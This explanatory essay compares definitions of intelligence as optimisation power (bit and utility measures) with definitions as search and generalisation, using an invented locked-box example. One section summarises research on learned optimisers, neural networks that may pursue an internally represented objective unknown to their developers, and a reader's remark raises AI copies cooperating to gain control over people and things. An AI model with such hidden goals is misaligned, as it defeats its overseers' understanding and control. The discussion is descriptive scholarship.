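# Definitions of intelligence: optimisation and search versus generalisation

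## What a definition of intelligence has to do, and the terms it uses

People call humans, some animals and, more recently, some machines intelligent when they solve problems, learn or pursue goals well. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed dozens of definitions of intelligence but have agreed on none. In artificial intelligence (AI), much of the disagreement is between two families of definitions. In the first, intelligence is the ability to bring about preferred outcomes or to search well for solutions. In the second, it is the ability to cope with unfamiliar situations and to learn a lot from little experience.

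Suppose two systems solve the same problem, one by trying every possibility until something works and the other by understanding the problem and going straight to the answer. Someone who judges intelligence by results will call the two equally intelligent, or separate them only by the time they took, while someone who judges it by understanding will say that the first showed hardly any intelligence and succeeded because there were few enough possibilities to try them all.

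Psychologists argued over a version of this a century ago. Edward Thorndike shut cats and dogs in cages that opened when the animal pulled or pressed the right part of a mechanism. He concluded that the animals learned to link impulses with perceptions and did not reason. In *Kohler's objections to Thorndike's Puzzle Box approach*, an excerpt from *The Mentality of Apes*, Wolfgang Kohler (1925) objected that the animals often could not see the essential parts of the apparatus. An animal that cannot see them has nothing to apply its intelligence to, so its trial and error is little evidence of whether it could have done better. Kohler's own apes could see the problem in front of them. *Problem Solving*, an overview of the psychology of problem solving, describes how the ape Sultan, after a few minutes, joined two sticks together and used them to pull in a banana that was out of reach. Kohler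 took such cases as evidence of insight.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) explains why we rarely ask whether a person's skill reflects general ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and could have used the same general ability to learn many other things. We can't infer this about a chess program, because its programmers may have done all the learning.

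### What seventy definitions have in common

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter looked for common ground among some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. The definitions vary widely. One psychologist defines intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", another as whatever intelligence tests measure, and two AI researchers define it as the power to find an adequate solution quickly in a search space that looks immense. Legg and Hutter still found three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent (a system that observes and acts) as it deals with an environment, it relates to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these features into a single sentence, which defines intelligence as an agent's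 "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

Chollet observes that this sentence has two parts, with "achieving goals" concerning skill at particular tasks and "in a wide range of environments" concerning generality and adaptation. Most definitions, he says, contain one or the other but often not both. He traces the same split through the history of AI. In 1968 Marvin Minsky described the field as making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them, and a purpose-built program can satisfy that description. A rival description, which José Hernández-Orallo paraphrased from John McCarthy, is making machines do tasks they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for.

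How far the two halves can be separated depends on what "wide range" means. An engineer who knows the whole range beforehand can prepare a machine for each environment, and the machine will then achieve goals across the range without adapting to anything. Legg and Hutter regard the ability to learn and adapt as implicit in their definition, since an agent needs it to succeed widely. Chollet similarly reads the definition as covering tasks that the agent may not know in advance, but doubts that measuring skill captures this. Chollet argues that developers can use unlimited built-in knowledge or training data to "buy" as much skill as they like, which hides how well the system itself generalises.

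Legg and Hutter don't equate intelligence with brute force either. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where they turn their one-sentence definition into a formula, they write that solving a hard problem at once may reflect only experience, and that solving it in the very long run may take little intelligence, because an agent can simply try a vast number of solutions. They emphasise instead the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as the problem allows. So even a definition in terms of goals can accommodate the intuition that an exhaustive searcher is less intelligent than an agent that learns quickly. The dispute is over whether speed and breadth of success fully explain that intuition.

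### Four tests for a definition

No experiment could show that one of these definitions is the true one, because the everyday word "intelligence" is too loose to have a single exact meaning. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had the same problem with "probability". In 1950 he described a way to handle it, called explication, which replaces a vague concept with an exact one designed for a purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains that no such replacement is correct or incorrect, though one can serve its purpose better than another. Carnap proposed four tests for a replacement, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

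The new concept should be similar enough to the old one that people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old. It can still differ considerably, as when biologists gained by no longer counting whales as fish. It should be exact, with rules of use clear enough to connect it to other scientific concepts. It should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant that scientists can state many general laws or theorems with its help. Simplicity ranks last, so the concept should be only as simple as the other three tests permit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the example of "planet". The definition that the International Astronomical Union adopted in 2006 was much clearer than the old usage and preserved most of it, since only Pluto, of the nine recognised planets, lost its status.

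The computer scientist Pei Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and Joseph Chen, in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), have applied the tests to intelligence. On similarity, Wang holds that a definition must cover an ordinary human being, must not rule out animal or machine intelligence by definition, and must not count everything as intelligent, since most people would not call a sorting program intelligent. Chen gives a deliberately absurd example of a definition that fails the similarity test, intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres, which can be measured very exactly but has nothing to do with what anyone means by the word.

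An exact definition cannot use terms such as "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness", which need defining as much as intelligence does. Chen adds that the terms must mean the same thing for people and machines. "Memory" does not, because one can add more of it to a computer.

Wang and Chen judge the fruitfulness of a definition differently. For Wang, a fruitful definition helps the builder of an AI system decide which features of human intelligence the system must reproduce and which it can omit. Chen looks for a test that can be carried out, and for evidence that whoever does better on the test also does better in similar situations outside it.

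The tests for a good definition conflict with one another. Chen notes that defining intelligence as the speed of solving 1,000 equations is simple and exact but far from the ordinary notion. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what intelligence tests test. He admitted that this definition was narrow but accepted it because it made intelligence measurable. Chen thinks this benefit does not justify the definition once machines are included in the comparison. The definition leaves out infants and animals, who cannot sit the test, and developers can train a system on one subtest after another without giving it any ability beyond them.

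Wang and Chen start from the same four tests but reach different definitions. Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, while Chen defines it as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions. Wang concedes that researchers weigh the tests subjectively when they conflict, which makes the difference less surprising. The tests are much better for ruling out a bad definition than for choosing between two respectable ones.

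The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject without solving the original problem. Carnap replied that many such problems arise only because ordinary language is vague, and that a more precise problem should replace them. Similarly, a critic can say that defining intelligence by results changes the subject to mere effectiveness, and a defender can answer that everyday usage left open whether the exhaustive searcher is intelligent.

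Carnap concluded, as Chen recounts, that people had been using "probability" for two concepts, the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no broader concept covered both. Scholars who attacked one another's definitions were often defining different things. The same could be true of "intelligence", and the two halves of Legg and Hutter's sentence are the obvious candidates for the two concepts.

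### The terms

An agent is a system that observes and acts, and its environment is whatever it acts on and receives observations from. The history is the sequence of observations and actions so far. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does after each possible history. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses the number of heads, winning a dollar if it is right. "Always guess one" is the best policy for fair coins, since it wins half the time. Another policy makes more use of the history by counting past heads and changing its guess if the coins look biased.

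Judging success requires some account of which outcomes are better. A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better without specifying by how much they differ. Legg and Hutter use a richer measure, a numerical reward that the environment sends to the agent with each observation.

Search means generating candidates and testing them against a criterion, either in the world or in a model of it. Generalisation means doing well on cases that differ from those the developers built the system for or trained it on. Chollet ranks generalisation by degree. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by running through every continuation does not generalise, however many positions it handles, because nothing in the game is uncertain for it. An image classifier that sorts new photographs of cats and dogs generalises locally, because the examples are new but the task is familiar. A robot that could make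 coffee in any kitchen would generalise broadly, and a system that could take on entirely new kinds of task would show extreme generalisation. Chollet also distinguishes cases that are new only to the system from cases that are new to its developer as well, since a developer may have foreseen a situation the system has never met and programmed the system to handle it.

Skill is performance at a given task, regardless of how the system acquired it. Priors are what a system knows or assumes about a task before any experience of it, and sample efficiency is how little experience the system needs to reach a given level of skill. The two are easy to confuse from a system's behaviour alone, because a system with the answer built in needs no experience.

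A world model is an internal representation that predicts the consequences of an agent's actions, including actions the agent has never tried. An agent may hold several candidate models at once and discard those that its observations contradict.

Kolmogorov complexity, finally, measures how far an object resists a short description, so regular patterns lower it. It is the length of the shortest program that produces the object on a fixed reference computer. For a string of binary digits x,

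K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x },

where U is the reference computer, p a program for it and l(p) the length of that program in bits. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long string of coin tosses almost always has high complexity, since no program much shorter than the string will reproduce it. Switching to another reference computer adds at most a constant, namely the length of a program with which the new machine imitates the old one. The drawback is that no general procedure computes K, so in practice researchers can only approximate it.

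### The box example

An invented example brings these terms together. There is a large supply of locked boxes, and each lock has ten two-way switches, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible codes. One code opens the box, another sounds an alarm, and the other 1,022 do nothing. The alarm does not jam the lock, so an agent that sets it off can keep trying. Each box has a different row of marks on its lid. A hidden mechanism, which has the same design in every box, determines both the opening code and the alarm code from the marks. Thorndike's mechanisms were also hidden, but here the marks are visible, so an agent that knows how the mechanism works can apply that knowledge to them.

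The box is the environment. Entering a code is an action, and the agent observes the marks and what happens after each attempt. The usual preference ordering ranks an open box above a closed one, but a different ordering could rank the alarm going off highest.

Four systems try to open the boxes. The searcher ignores the marks and enters the codes in order until the box opens. If the opening code is equally likely to be anywhere in that order, this takes (1 + 1,024) / 2 = 512.5 tries on average, and 1,024 at worst. The table lists the opening codes of 20 particular boxes, identified by their marks. It opens any of those 20 on the first try but has no entry for any other box.

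The policy learner was trained on many boxes and their opening codes, and it learned which code goes with which marks, so it can open new boxes. But it has learned nothing about alarms or what happens inside the lock. The model learner has learned how the mechanism works. Given the marks, it can work out what each of the 1,024 codes would do before it touches a switch, so it has a world model in the sense above.

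Kolmogorov complexity is one way to distinguish a list from a mechanism. Each opening code takes ten bits to write, so a list of the codes grows by ten bits with every box, whereas a description of the mechanism stays the same length however many boxes there are.

If all four systems are given one of the table's 20 boxes, the table, the policy learner and the model learner each enter the right code at the first attempt. The searcher does too if that code is the first one it tries. Someone who saw only that box open could not tell which system had opened it.

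## Intelligence as optimisation power

Someone who judges only by results gives all four systems the same credit when the box opens. In *Optimization* (2008), the AI researcher and blogger Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to quantify that credit. His measure, optimisation power, measures how small a target a system hits in a large space of possibilities. For example, only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a car's atoms would produce anything that drives, so whoever builds a working car has hit a very small target.

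### The measure in bits

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) gives the calculation. It needs a preference ordering over the possible outcomes. Rank the outcomes from worst to best, find the one the agent reached, and work out what share of all the outcomes is at least as good. The optimisation power of outcome x is minus the base-2 logarithm of that share:

OP(x) = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as x / number of all outcomes).

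*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (mattmacdermott, 2023) gives the example of an agent that reaches the second best of eight outcomes. Two outcomes, the best and the one it reached, are at least that good, so the share is 2/8, or 1/4, and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst. Each further bit halves the share, and 20 bits corresponds to about one in a million.

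Simple counting fails for the locked box. The box ends up either open or closed, so opening it is the better of two outcomes and earns 1 bit, no matter how many codes the lock has. The remedy is to weight the outcomes by how probable they would have been by default:

OP(x) = −log₂ p(an outcome at least as good as x),

where p is the default distribution. If the default is to enter one random code, the box opens with probability 1/1,024, and opening it earns 10 bits.

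All four systems get these 10 bits on a box that is in the table. On any other box, the table scores 0, while the other three systems still score 10. The number of attempts doesn't affect the score, because the formula contains only the outcome and the default. Critics who define intelligence as a kind of search complain that the formula ignores how a system got its result.

The calculation also depends on knowing what the agent prefers. Any behaviour looks like perfect optimisation if the observer can choose the preferences afterwards. Thirty coin tosses always produce a sequence whose probability was about one in a billion, which would count as 30 bits of optimisation if an agent had wanted that sequence. Yudkowsky guards against this by asking whether ascribing a goal to a system shortens the description of what it does. Specifying one particular sequence as the goal takes as many bits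 as specifying the sequence itself, so it saves nothing. The saving is large for a chess computer, because an observer who knows only that it plays to win, and plays well, can predict the result without predicting a single move. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure of how far a system pursues a goal, which an observer can use with one known set of preferences or with a class of candidates.

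### How the default changes the score

Opening the box scores 10 bits when the default is trying one random code. Other defaults give very different scores for the same result.

| Default | Chance that the box opens | Score for opening it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switches alone | 0 | infinite |
| Enter one random code | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| Enter 512 different random codes | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Enter all 1,024 codes | 1 | 0 bits |

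The searcher needs 512.5 tries on average, so a random agent could try roughly 512 codes with the same effort. If we use that agent as the default, the searcher's score falls to 1 bit. The other three systems need one try each, so their default is a random agent with one try, and they score 10 bits. Matching the default to the effort fits the intuition that the searcher did little. But the formula doesn't require this matching, and all four systems score 1 bit if we apply the 512-code default to each of them.

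Yudkowsky interprets the score as how surprised an observer would be by the outcome if they assumed nothing was optimising for it. He notes that people rarely judge achievements this way. They take human ability for granted, so a solution obvious to them seems probable from the start and earns little credit, even if a chimpanzee could hardly find it. He thinks this is one reason people said AI had made no progress.

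It can be hard to say what would have happened without the optimiser. *Meaning & Agency* (2023, quoted in a comment on *Optimisation Measures*) uses Yudkowsky's example of a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The natural default for comparison is a friend who turns at random at each junction. Yudkowsky expects the real friend's turns to look random to him too, but he also expects to arrive on time whichever turns the friend takes. To construct the default, he has to forget that the friend is competent while keeping everything else he knows about the city. The essay suggests that a precise procedure for this would probably already need a way to detect agents. In the box example, the default is easy to specify because the lock has a known number of codes. Nobody has such a number for a new medicine, for example, and Yudkowsky accepts that we can't calculate exact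 optimisation power for most real problems. He regards the exact measure as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

### What "efficient" and "cross-domain" add

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and each adjective excludes a different kind of system. In a reply to a comment under *Measuring Optimization Power*, he wrote that he does not equate intelligence with a number of bits in an arbitrary domain.

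If intelligence requires efficiency, natural selection doesn't qualify, or at least scores very low. Evolution produced the butterfly, which no engineer can build, but Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid by human standards. It tests its designs by running them. Given the same 3.85 billion years and about 10⁴⁴ experiments, he argues, human engineers would produce things far superior to anything in biology. To account for efficiency, he suggested either dividing optimisation power by the resources used or counting the optimisation that had already gone into the system.

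The table scores differently under the two suggestions. It achieves 10 bits with one try, while the searcher needs 512.5 tries on average, or about 0.02 bits per try. Measured this way, the table is hundreds of times more efficient. But someone had to find the 20 codes before writing them down, and if that person worked through the codes in order, making the table took about 10,250 tries.

The term "cross-domain" in Yudkowsky's definition excludes specialists. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, and neither can do the other's job, but a human who watches both might build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could optimise positions on a chessboard and nothing else. Kasparov could have stopped it by kicking it off the table, which it could neither foresee nor resist. Yudkowsky expects an intelligent system to achieve impressive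 things with reasonable resources when it meets something new or the rules change a little, but he doesn't require success in every conceivable universe, which he says the "no free lunch" theorems rule out.

Yudkowsky's definition thus includes generalisation, although the bit formula does not. It is unclear how much generalisation the definition requires, because he does not specify what counts as a domain. The policy learner and the model learner can open boxes they have never seen, but they can't do anything else. The searcher would work on any lock whose codes it can list, and is arguably the most cross-domain of the four systems as well as the least efficient.

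Luke Muehlhauser adopted the definition in 2013 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. In MIRI's *What is Intelligence?*, he starts from Legg and Hutter's sentence about achieving goals in a wide range of environments and calls that ability "optimization power". This stretches the term, since Yudkowsky's measure in bits scores a single outcome. Muehlhauser likes the idea because it is based on a system's performance, not its internal workings. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a later text from the website of a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, keeps this focus. Muehlhauser then defines intelligence as optimisation power divided by resources used, so if two agents are equally able to get what they prefer, the one that needs far fewer resources is optimising more intelligently.

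Muehlhauser admits that this is imprecise and compares it with the term "self-driving car", which had only vague definitions for decades while engineers made steady progress. In a footnote he suggests making it more exact by fixing a standard distribution of preferences and another of environments, and by penalising the use of resources. The distributions could favour what people care about, for example by giving science more weight than abstract painting.

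### Exhaustive search and the cost of resources

The measure favours brute force unless it accounts for resources. Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on Yudkowsky's posts, pointed out under *Optimization* that if one ignores the time taken and the number of candidates tested, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. He raised the point again when Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, asked in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) whether there was an agreed measure. Tyler saw no point in a measure that gave the maximum score to a "brain-dead algorithm".

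Armstrong answered that the measure already accounts for the resources a system uses, because it is based on the outcome the system actually achieves. If an AI is still searching when someone smashes it after a year, it has achieved nothing and scores zero. The score applies to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, rather than to an algorithm in the abstract. Tyler largely conceded this. Suppose entering a code takes one second and the agent has one minute. The searcher then has a 60/1,024 chance of opening the box and an average score of about 0.6 bits, while the three other systems still score 10 on a box in the table. With 17 minutes and 4 seconds, the searcher can enter every code and also scores 10.

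Armstrong's reply successfully defends the measure as a description of what a system will achieve. It helps less if the score is meant to reflect intelligence, because a longer deadline adds 9.4 bits to the searcher's score without changing the searcher.

Dividing by resources was meant to solve this, but the economist Robin Hanson objected that the division makes little sense. Economists describe what a system can produce with a production function, which gives the output at a task for every combination of inputs and other features. Its partial derivatives show how much the output rises when one input increases and the rest stay fixed. Hanson did not think this would be easy, because someone would still have to group very different tasks and inputs together and decide which inputs or features count as the system's "intelligence".

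Yudkowsky replied in *Economic Definition of Intelligence* (2008), conceding that "divide by resources" was handwaving. He imagines one mind that achieves 40 bits of optimisation with a trillion operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he suspects that the second is much better designed, because it achieves 40 more bits with twice the operations. Doubling the number of tries in a random search adds only about one bit, since it roughly doubles the chance of success while that chance is small.

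Yudkowsky doubted that production functions would do better. They need a common unit for inputs and outputs. Economists use market prices, so buyers and sellers have already done the difficult work of valuing things. An economy's own prices also can't show how intelligent it is, because buyers and sellers might have set them foolishly. Yudkowsky would settle for a partial ordering, in which a system is more intelligent if it does better with the same resources. Hanson maintained that a production function, despite its omissions, is much closer to reality than division.

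A partial ordering leaves many pairs of systems unranked. The policy learner opens a new box in one try, compared with an average of 512.5 for the searcher, but unlike the searcher it first had to train on many boxes. If training boxes count as a resource, the ordering can't rank the two systems until someone decides how many tries a training box is worth.

The number of bits also doesn't always match a task's difficulty. A commenter named Toby asked Yudkowsky to compare two tasks of writing ten million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ, so the only solutions are all zeros and all ones, and solving it earns 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form a music file of a pleasant song. Far more strings satisfy this, so it earns fewer bits, even though it is hard and a few lines of code solve the first task. Yudkowsky answered that the first task is easy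 only for someone who sees the short program. A solver who could only submit random strings and learn whether each one passed would find it harder than the song. For such cases, he proposed measuring how hard it is to find an algorithm that solves the task. This is reasonable, but it makes difficulty depend on the searcher and its methods, which the bit measure leaves out.

### Wealth and power

Hanson also asked how optimisation power differs from wealth and power, which let people reach unlikely outcomes too. Someone who pays a locksmith to open the box gets the same 10 bits as the model learner.

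The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a version of this objection in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). When he defined intelligence in conversation as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, the other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concludes that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. He thinks political power comes mostly from authority and trust, which make large numbers of people cooperate with someone, and much less from brilliant scheming. Conversely, Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, though a country with many Trevithicks could build an empire.

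Stalin's example counts against defining intelligence by success alone. Yudkowsky can answer that a dictator commands enormous resources, and that the word "efficient" is in his definition to discount them. But then he needs an exchange rate for an army or a loyal civil service, and Hanson's first objection applies again. We could avoid the exchange rate by taking as the default what an average person would have achieved in the same office, and crediting Stalin only with the difference. But this would give him no credit for whatever ability he used to reach the office. One reader of Patel's essay replied that pursuing large goals takes both intelligent planning and the means to control people and things, and that AI systems running in thousands of cooperating copies might combine the two. This reader accepts that intelligence and power are different, and disputes only how reassuring the difference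 is.

### Measures that use utilities

Yudkowsky's measure in bits does not account for how much better one outcome is than another. Armstrong complained that an AI could find a solution ten thousand bits harder to reach than the human one but only slightly better. Several people have therefore tried to base the measure on a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

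Utilities have no natural zero or unit. Multiplying them all by 5, or adding 3 to each, leaves every choice the same, so a sound measure of optimisation power must give the same result after either operation. One formula, adapted from a 2012 proposal by Alex Altair, divides the gain in expected utility by the expected utility of the default. Its result changes when a constant is added. A rise from 1 to 2 scores 1, but if we add 9 to every utility, the same rise goes from 10 to 11 and scores 0.1.

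*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to avoid this by measuring every utility from the worst outcome. The score is minus the logarithm of the share of the default's expected utility, measured this way, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. If an open box has utility 1 and a closed box 0, only the open box contributes, so the share is 1 and opening the box scores 0 bits. Adding an impossible explosion with utility −1 puts the open box 2 above the worst outcome and the closed box 1 above it. The share falls to 2/1,025 and the score rises to 9 bits. mattmacdermott rejected the formula for this kind of sensitivity, although he says an imaginary disaster lowers the score, whereas here it raises it.

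John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, connected utility to bits by another route. An efficient code gives short descriptions to states that a chosen probability model considers likely. For any utility function u we can choose a model that considers good states likely, with P(x) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z, where α is any positive number and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The description of state x then has length

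−log₂ P(x) = log₂ Z − αu(x).

If states of the world with higher utility have shorter descriptions, an agent that maximises expected utility also minimises the expected length of the world's description. In Wentworth's example, piles of lumber have a long description under a model that expects a house, and building the house makes the description shorter. The expected length is the sum of two terms, one for how unpredictable the world is and one for how far it differs from the model, so we can think of the agent as making the world resemble its model.

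The result is correct but does not set a scale. Opening the box shortens the description by 1 bit if α is 1 and by 10 bits if α is 10, and α can be chosen freely. As mattmacdermott points out, the bits in this construction are relabelled units of utility.

mattmacdermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, then asked whether any measure could have all the properties they wanted. They compare the default distribution p with the distribution pₐ that results from an action a, and state six formal requirements:

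1. The score varies continuously with the two distributions and the utilities.
2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive constant does not change it.
3. Adding a constant to all utilities does not change it.
4. It is zero if the action leaves expected utility unchanged.
5. An action with higher expected utility has a higher score.
6. If an agent chooses between two actions by lot, its score is the corresponding average of their scores.

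They add an informal requirement that the measure be "interesting and not weird", and in particular that it not merely restate expected utility. Their theorem, for a finite set of outcomes, is that a measure meets the six formal requirements only if it has the form

OP = c × (expected utility under pₐ − expected utility under p),

where c is a positive scaling factor that may depend on p and u. The sixth requirement makes the score an average of scores for single outcomes. By the fifth, this average ranks actions exactly as expected utility does, and a classic theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern implies that the outcome scores must then be the utilities themselves, up to a shift and a scale. The fourth fixes the shift. For the box, any such measure is just a multiple of the increase in the chance of opening it.

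The six requirements therefore lead back to expected utility, which the informal requirement forbids. A measure that meets all of the requirements might still be possible, because "interesting" has no exact meaning and a clever choice of c could produce something new. mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call the theorem moderately strong evidence against finding such a measure.

Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over an action's possible outcomes, fails three of the six criteria. First, an agent that picks one of eight equally likely outcomes at random scores about 1.1 bits on average, although it has improved nothing, because lucky picks add to the score and unlucky ones cannot take it below zero. Second, the score can change abruptly. The best of three equally likely outcomes scores 1.58 bits, but this drops to 0.58 as soon as the second best becomes equally good. Third, the measure can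 give a higher score to the worse action. If the three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, an action that always produces the middle one has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits, while a coin toss between the best and the worst has an expected utility of 2 and scores 0.79 bits.

Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the sixth requirement. His measure is the size of the smallest change to the default distribution that would do at least as well as the action did, so an action doesn't score higher for making changes that serve no purpose. The size of a change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard quantity from information theory, of the default distribution p from the new one. With a matching term for losses, this measure satisfies the other five requirements, but its scores differ greatly from Yudkowsky's. Raising the chance of opening the box from 1/1,024 to 1/2 scores about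 0.99 bits, and opening it with certainty scores infinitely many, because the divergence is infinite whenever the new distribution rules out something that was possible by default.

Altair came to think that optimisation needs only an ordering, and that utilities belong to the narrower subject of agents. A process can move things up a ranking from A to E without any numbers. Numbers become necessary when something has to choose between gambles, such as one on B or D and one on A or E. On this view, Yudkowsky's measure is not seriously flawed because it fails requirements about expected utility. But an ordering limits what we can calculate. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that there is no principled way to add up ranks over time. For an agent that passes through many states, we can identify the worst or median state, but we can't compute a total.

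## Intelligence as search

A score in bits depends only on the outcome and the default, so equally easy actions can score very differently. In a comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a reader imagines two buttons that are equally easy to press. One brings about the best possible world by the agent's own preferences, and the other produces a taco. Pressing the first button scores far higher on optimisation power. The reader calls the measure "behaviorist" because it ignores how the agent reached the outcome.

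Other researchers therefore look at the process that leads to an outcome, which they usually take to be some form of search.

### The heuristic search hypothesis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, gave the classic account of intelligence as search in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975). They describe a problem as a test that recognises solutions and a generator that produces candidates. For the locked box, the test is whether the box opens, and the simplest generator lists the codes in order. Their heuristic search hypothesis is that people and computers solve problems by generating candidates and modifying them step by step until one passes the test. They generalised this from twenty years of work with programs and did not claim to have proved it.

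Search is difficult because possibilities multiply. If every position in a game allows B moves and a program looks D moves ahead, there are B^D final positions (the "leaves" of the game tree). With 30 moves per position and a depth of 6, that makes

30⁶ = 729,000,000 leaves.

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that steers the search towards promising candidates. If a heuristic picks out three moves worth considering in each position, the tree shrinks to

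3⁶ = 729 leaves,

a million times fewer. The program could even look 18 moves ahead and still face only about 387 million leaves. The risk is that the best move is not among the three.

Newell and Simon concluded that search is fundamental to problem solving but that the amount of search does not measure intelligence. A problem is hard because solving it without intelligence would take a lot of search. Chess grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, while some chess programs of the time explored a million or more. Grandmasters search less mainly because they consider very few moves in each position, and to a lesser extent because they look less far ahead. They can do this because they recognise patterns on the board that suggest what to play. Newell and Simon estimated that master-level play requires around 50,000 of these patterns.

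Sometimes knowledge removes all branching. To solve AX + B = CX + D, a program could try one number after another for X. It could instead subtract CX and B from both sides and divide by A − C, with each step leading straight to the next. Newell and Simon still call this a search, with a tree that has a single branch.

This works only if the problem has some structure. Newell and Simon point out that if solutions were scattered at random, one system could be luckier than another but not more intelligent. On a box without marks, no method could improve on the searcher's average of 512.5 tries. The boxes in the example do have marks, and the searcher does badly because it ignores them.

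A system can also reduce the search it needs by describing the problem differently. For example, a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed has 62 squares, and the problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover them. Trying every arrangement would eventually show that they can't, but it would take a very long time. It is much quicker to notice that the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes can't cover the board. Newell and Simon would give a system that found this argument high marks for intelligence, but they add that it may still have had to search for a good way to represent the problem.

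They also thought brute force was unlikely to produce good chess. They underestimated it, since Deep Blue later beat Kasparov by searching on an enormous scale. This mistake doesn't undermine their account of intelligence, because they never equated intelligence with winning.

### What counts as an optimiser

Newell and Simon knew that their programs searched, because they and their colleagues had written them. Most AI systems today are neural networks, and their developers don't write the procedure that the network follows. Training produces it by adjusting the network's parameters. The AI researcher Daniel Filan worried that such a network might itself be optimising for something without its developers' knowledge. In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Filan asked for a definition that would let someone detect this from the algorithm alone, before running it.

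Filan argues that definitions of optimisation based on outcomes are inadequate. Under one such definition, a system optimises any quantity that would be much lower if the system were absent or behaved randomly. A bottle cap would then be optimising the amount of water in the bottle, even though it is only a rigid object whose designer did the optimising. Filan concedes that Yudkowsky can exclude the cap, since describing its shape is simpler than ascribing a goal to it. He therefore adds the example of his own liver, which is too complex to exclude in this way. He would earn no money without his liver, but it is not trying to raise his bank balance.

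In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan adds that real optimisers can fail the outcome test. He adapts a type of thought experiment from moral philosophy in which a person acts deliberately but could not have done otherwise. In the box example, suppose a locksmith is standing by to open the box if the model learner doesn't. The box would then open even without the model learner, although the learner is working to open it.

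Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) proposed a definition of the type Filan wanted in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Planning programs and the learning algorithms that train neural networks meet this definition, but bottle caps and most image classifiers do not. A table that stores a separate answer for every input never qualifies, however good its answers are.

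A trained network may or may not be an optimiser, depending on what training has produced. Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain why varied tasks might favour internal search. Training has P bits of optimisation power to spend on N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. It costs f(x) of those bits to produce a system that can do x bits of search for itself. Training must spread the remainder over all N situations, but the finished system can devote its whole search to the situation it is in. The total for each situation is therefore

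(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose that P is 1,000 bits and that producing a system capable of 10 bits of search uses 500 of them. With 20 situations, each gets 50 bits if the system doesn't search and 35 if it does. With 1,000 situations, each gets 1 bit without search and 10.5 with it, so search is much better. A penalty on running time instead favours heuristics worked out during training.

The model leaves out the possibility that one rule covers many situations. The policy learner opens unfamiliar boxes without searching because the same mechanism links marks to codes in all of them. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable simplifications and that "optimiser" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to tell whether a given network is one. In a later review of his own post, Filan wrote that he knew of no definition that refers to a system's mechanism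 and avoids his counterexamples.

### Selection, control and maps

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski objected that the 2019 definition covers only one of two things people call optimisation, which he names selection and control. A selection process can try any candidate, gets feedback on each one it tries, and is judged only by its final choice. Many optimisation algorithms work this way, and Demski also counts natural selection as an example. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets a single run, and every decision affects what it can do next.

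The difference matters for measuring optimisation power. A selection process has an explicit set of candidates, so we can compare its choice with a random one. The missile's other routes are only hypothetical, and observers may disagree about which to count.

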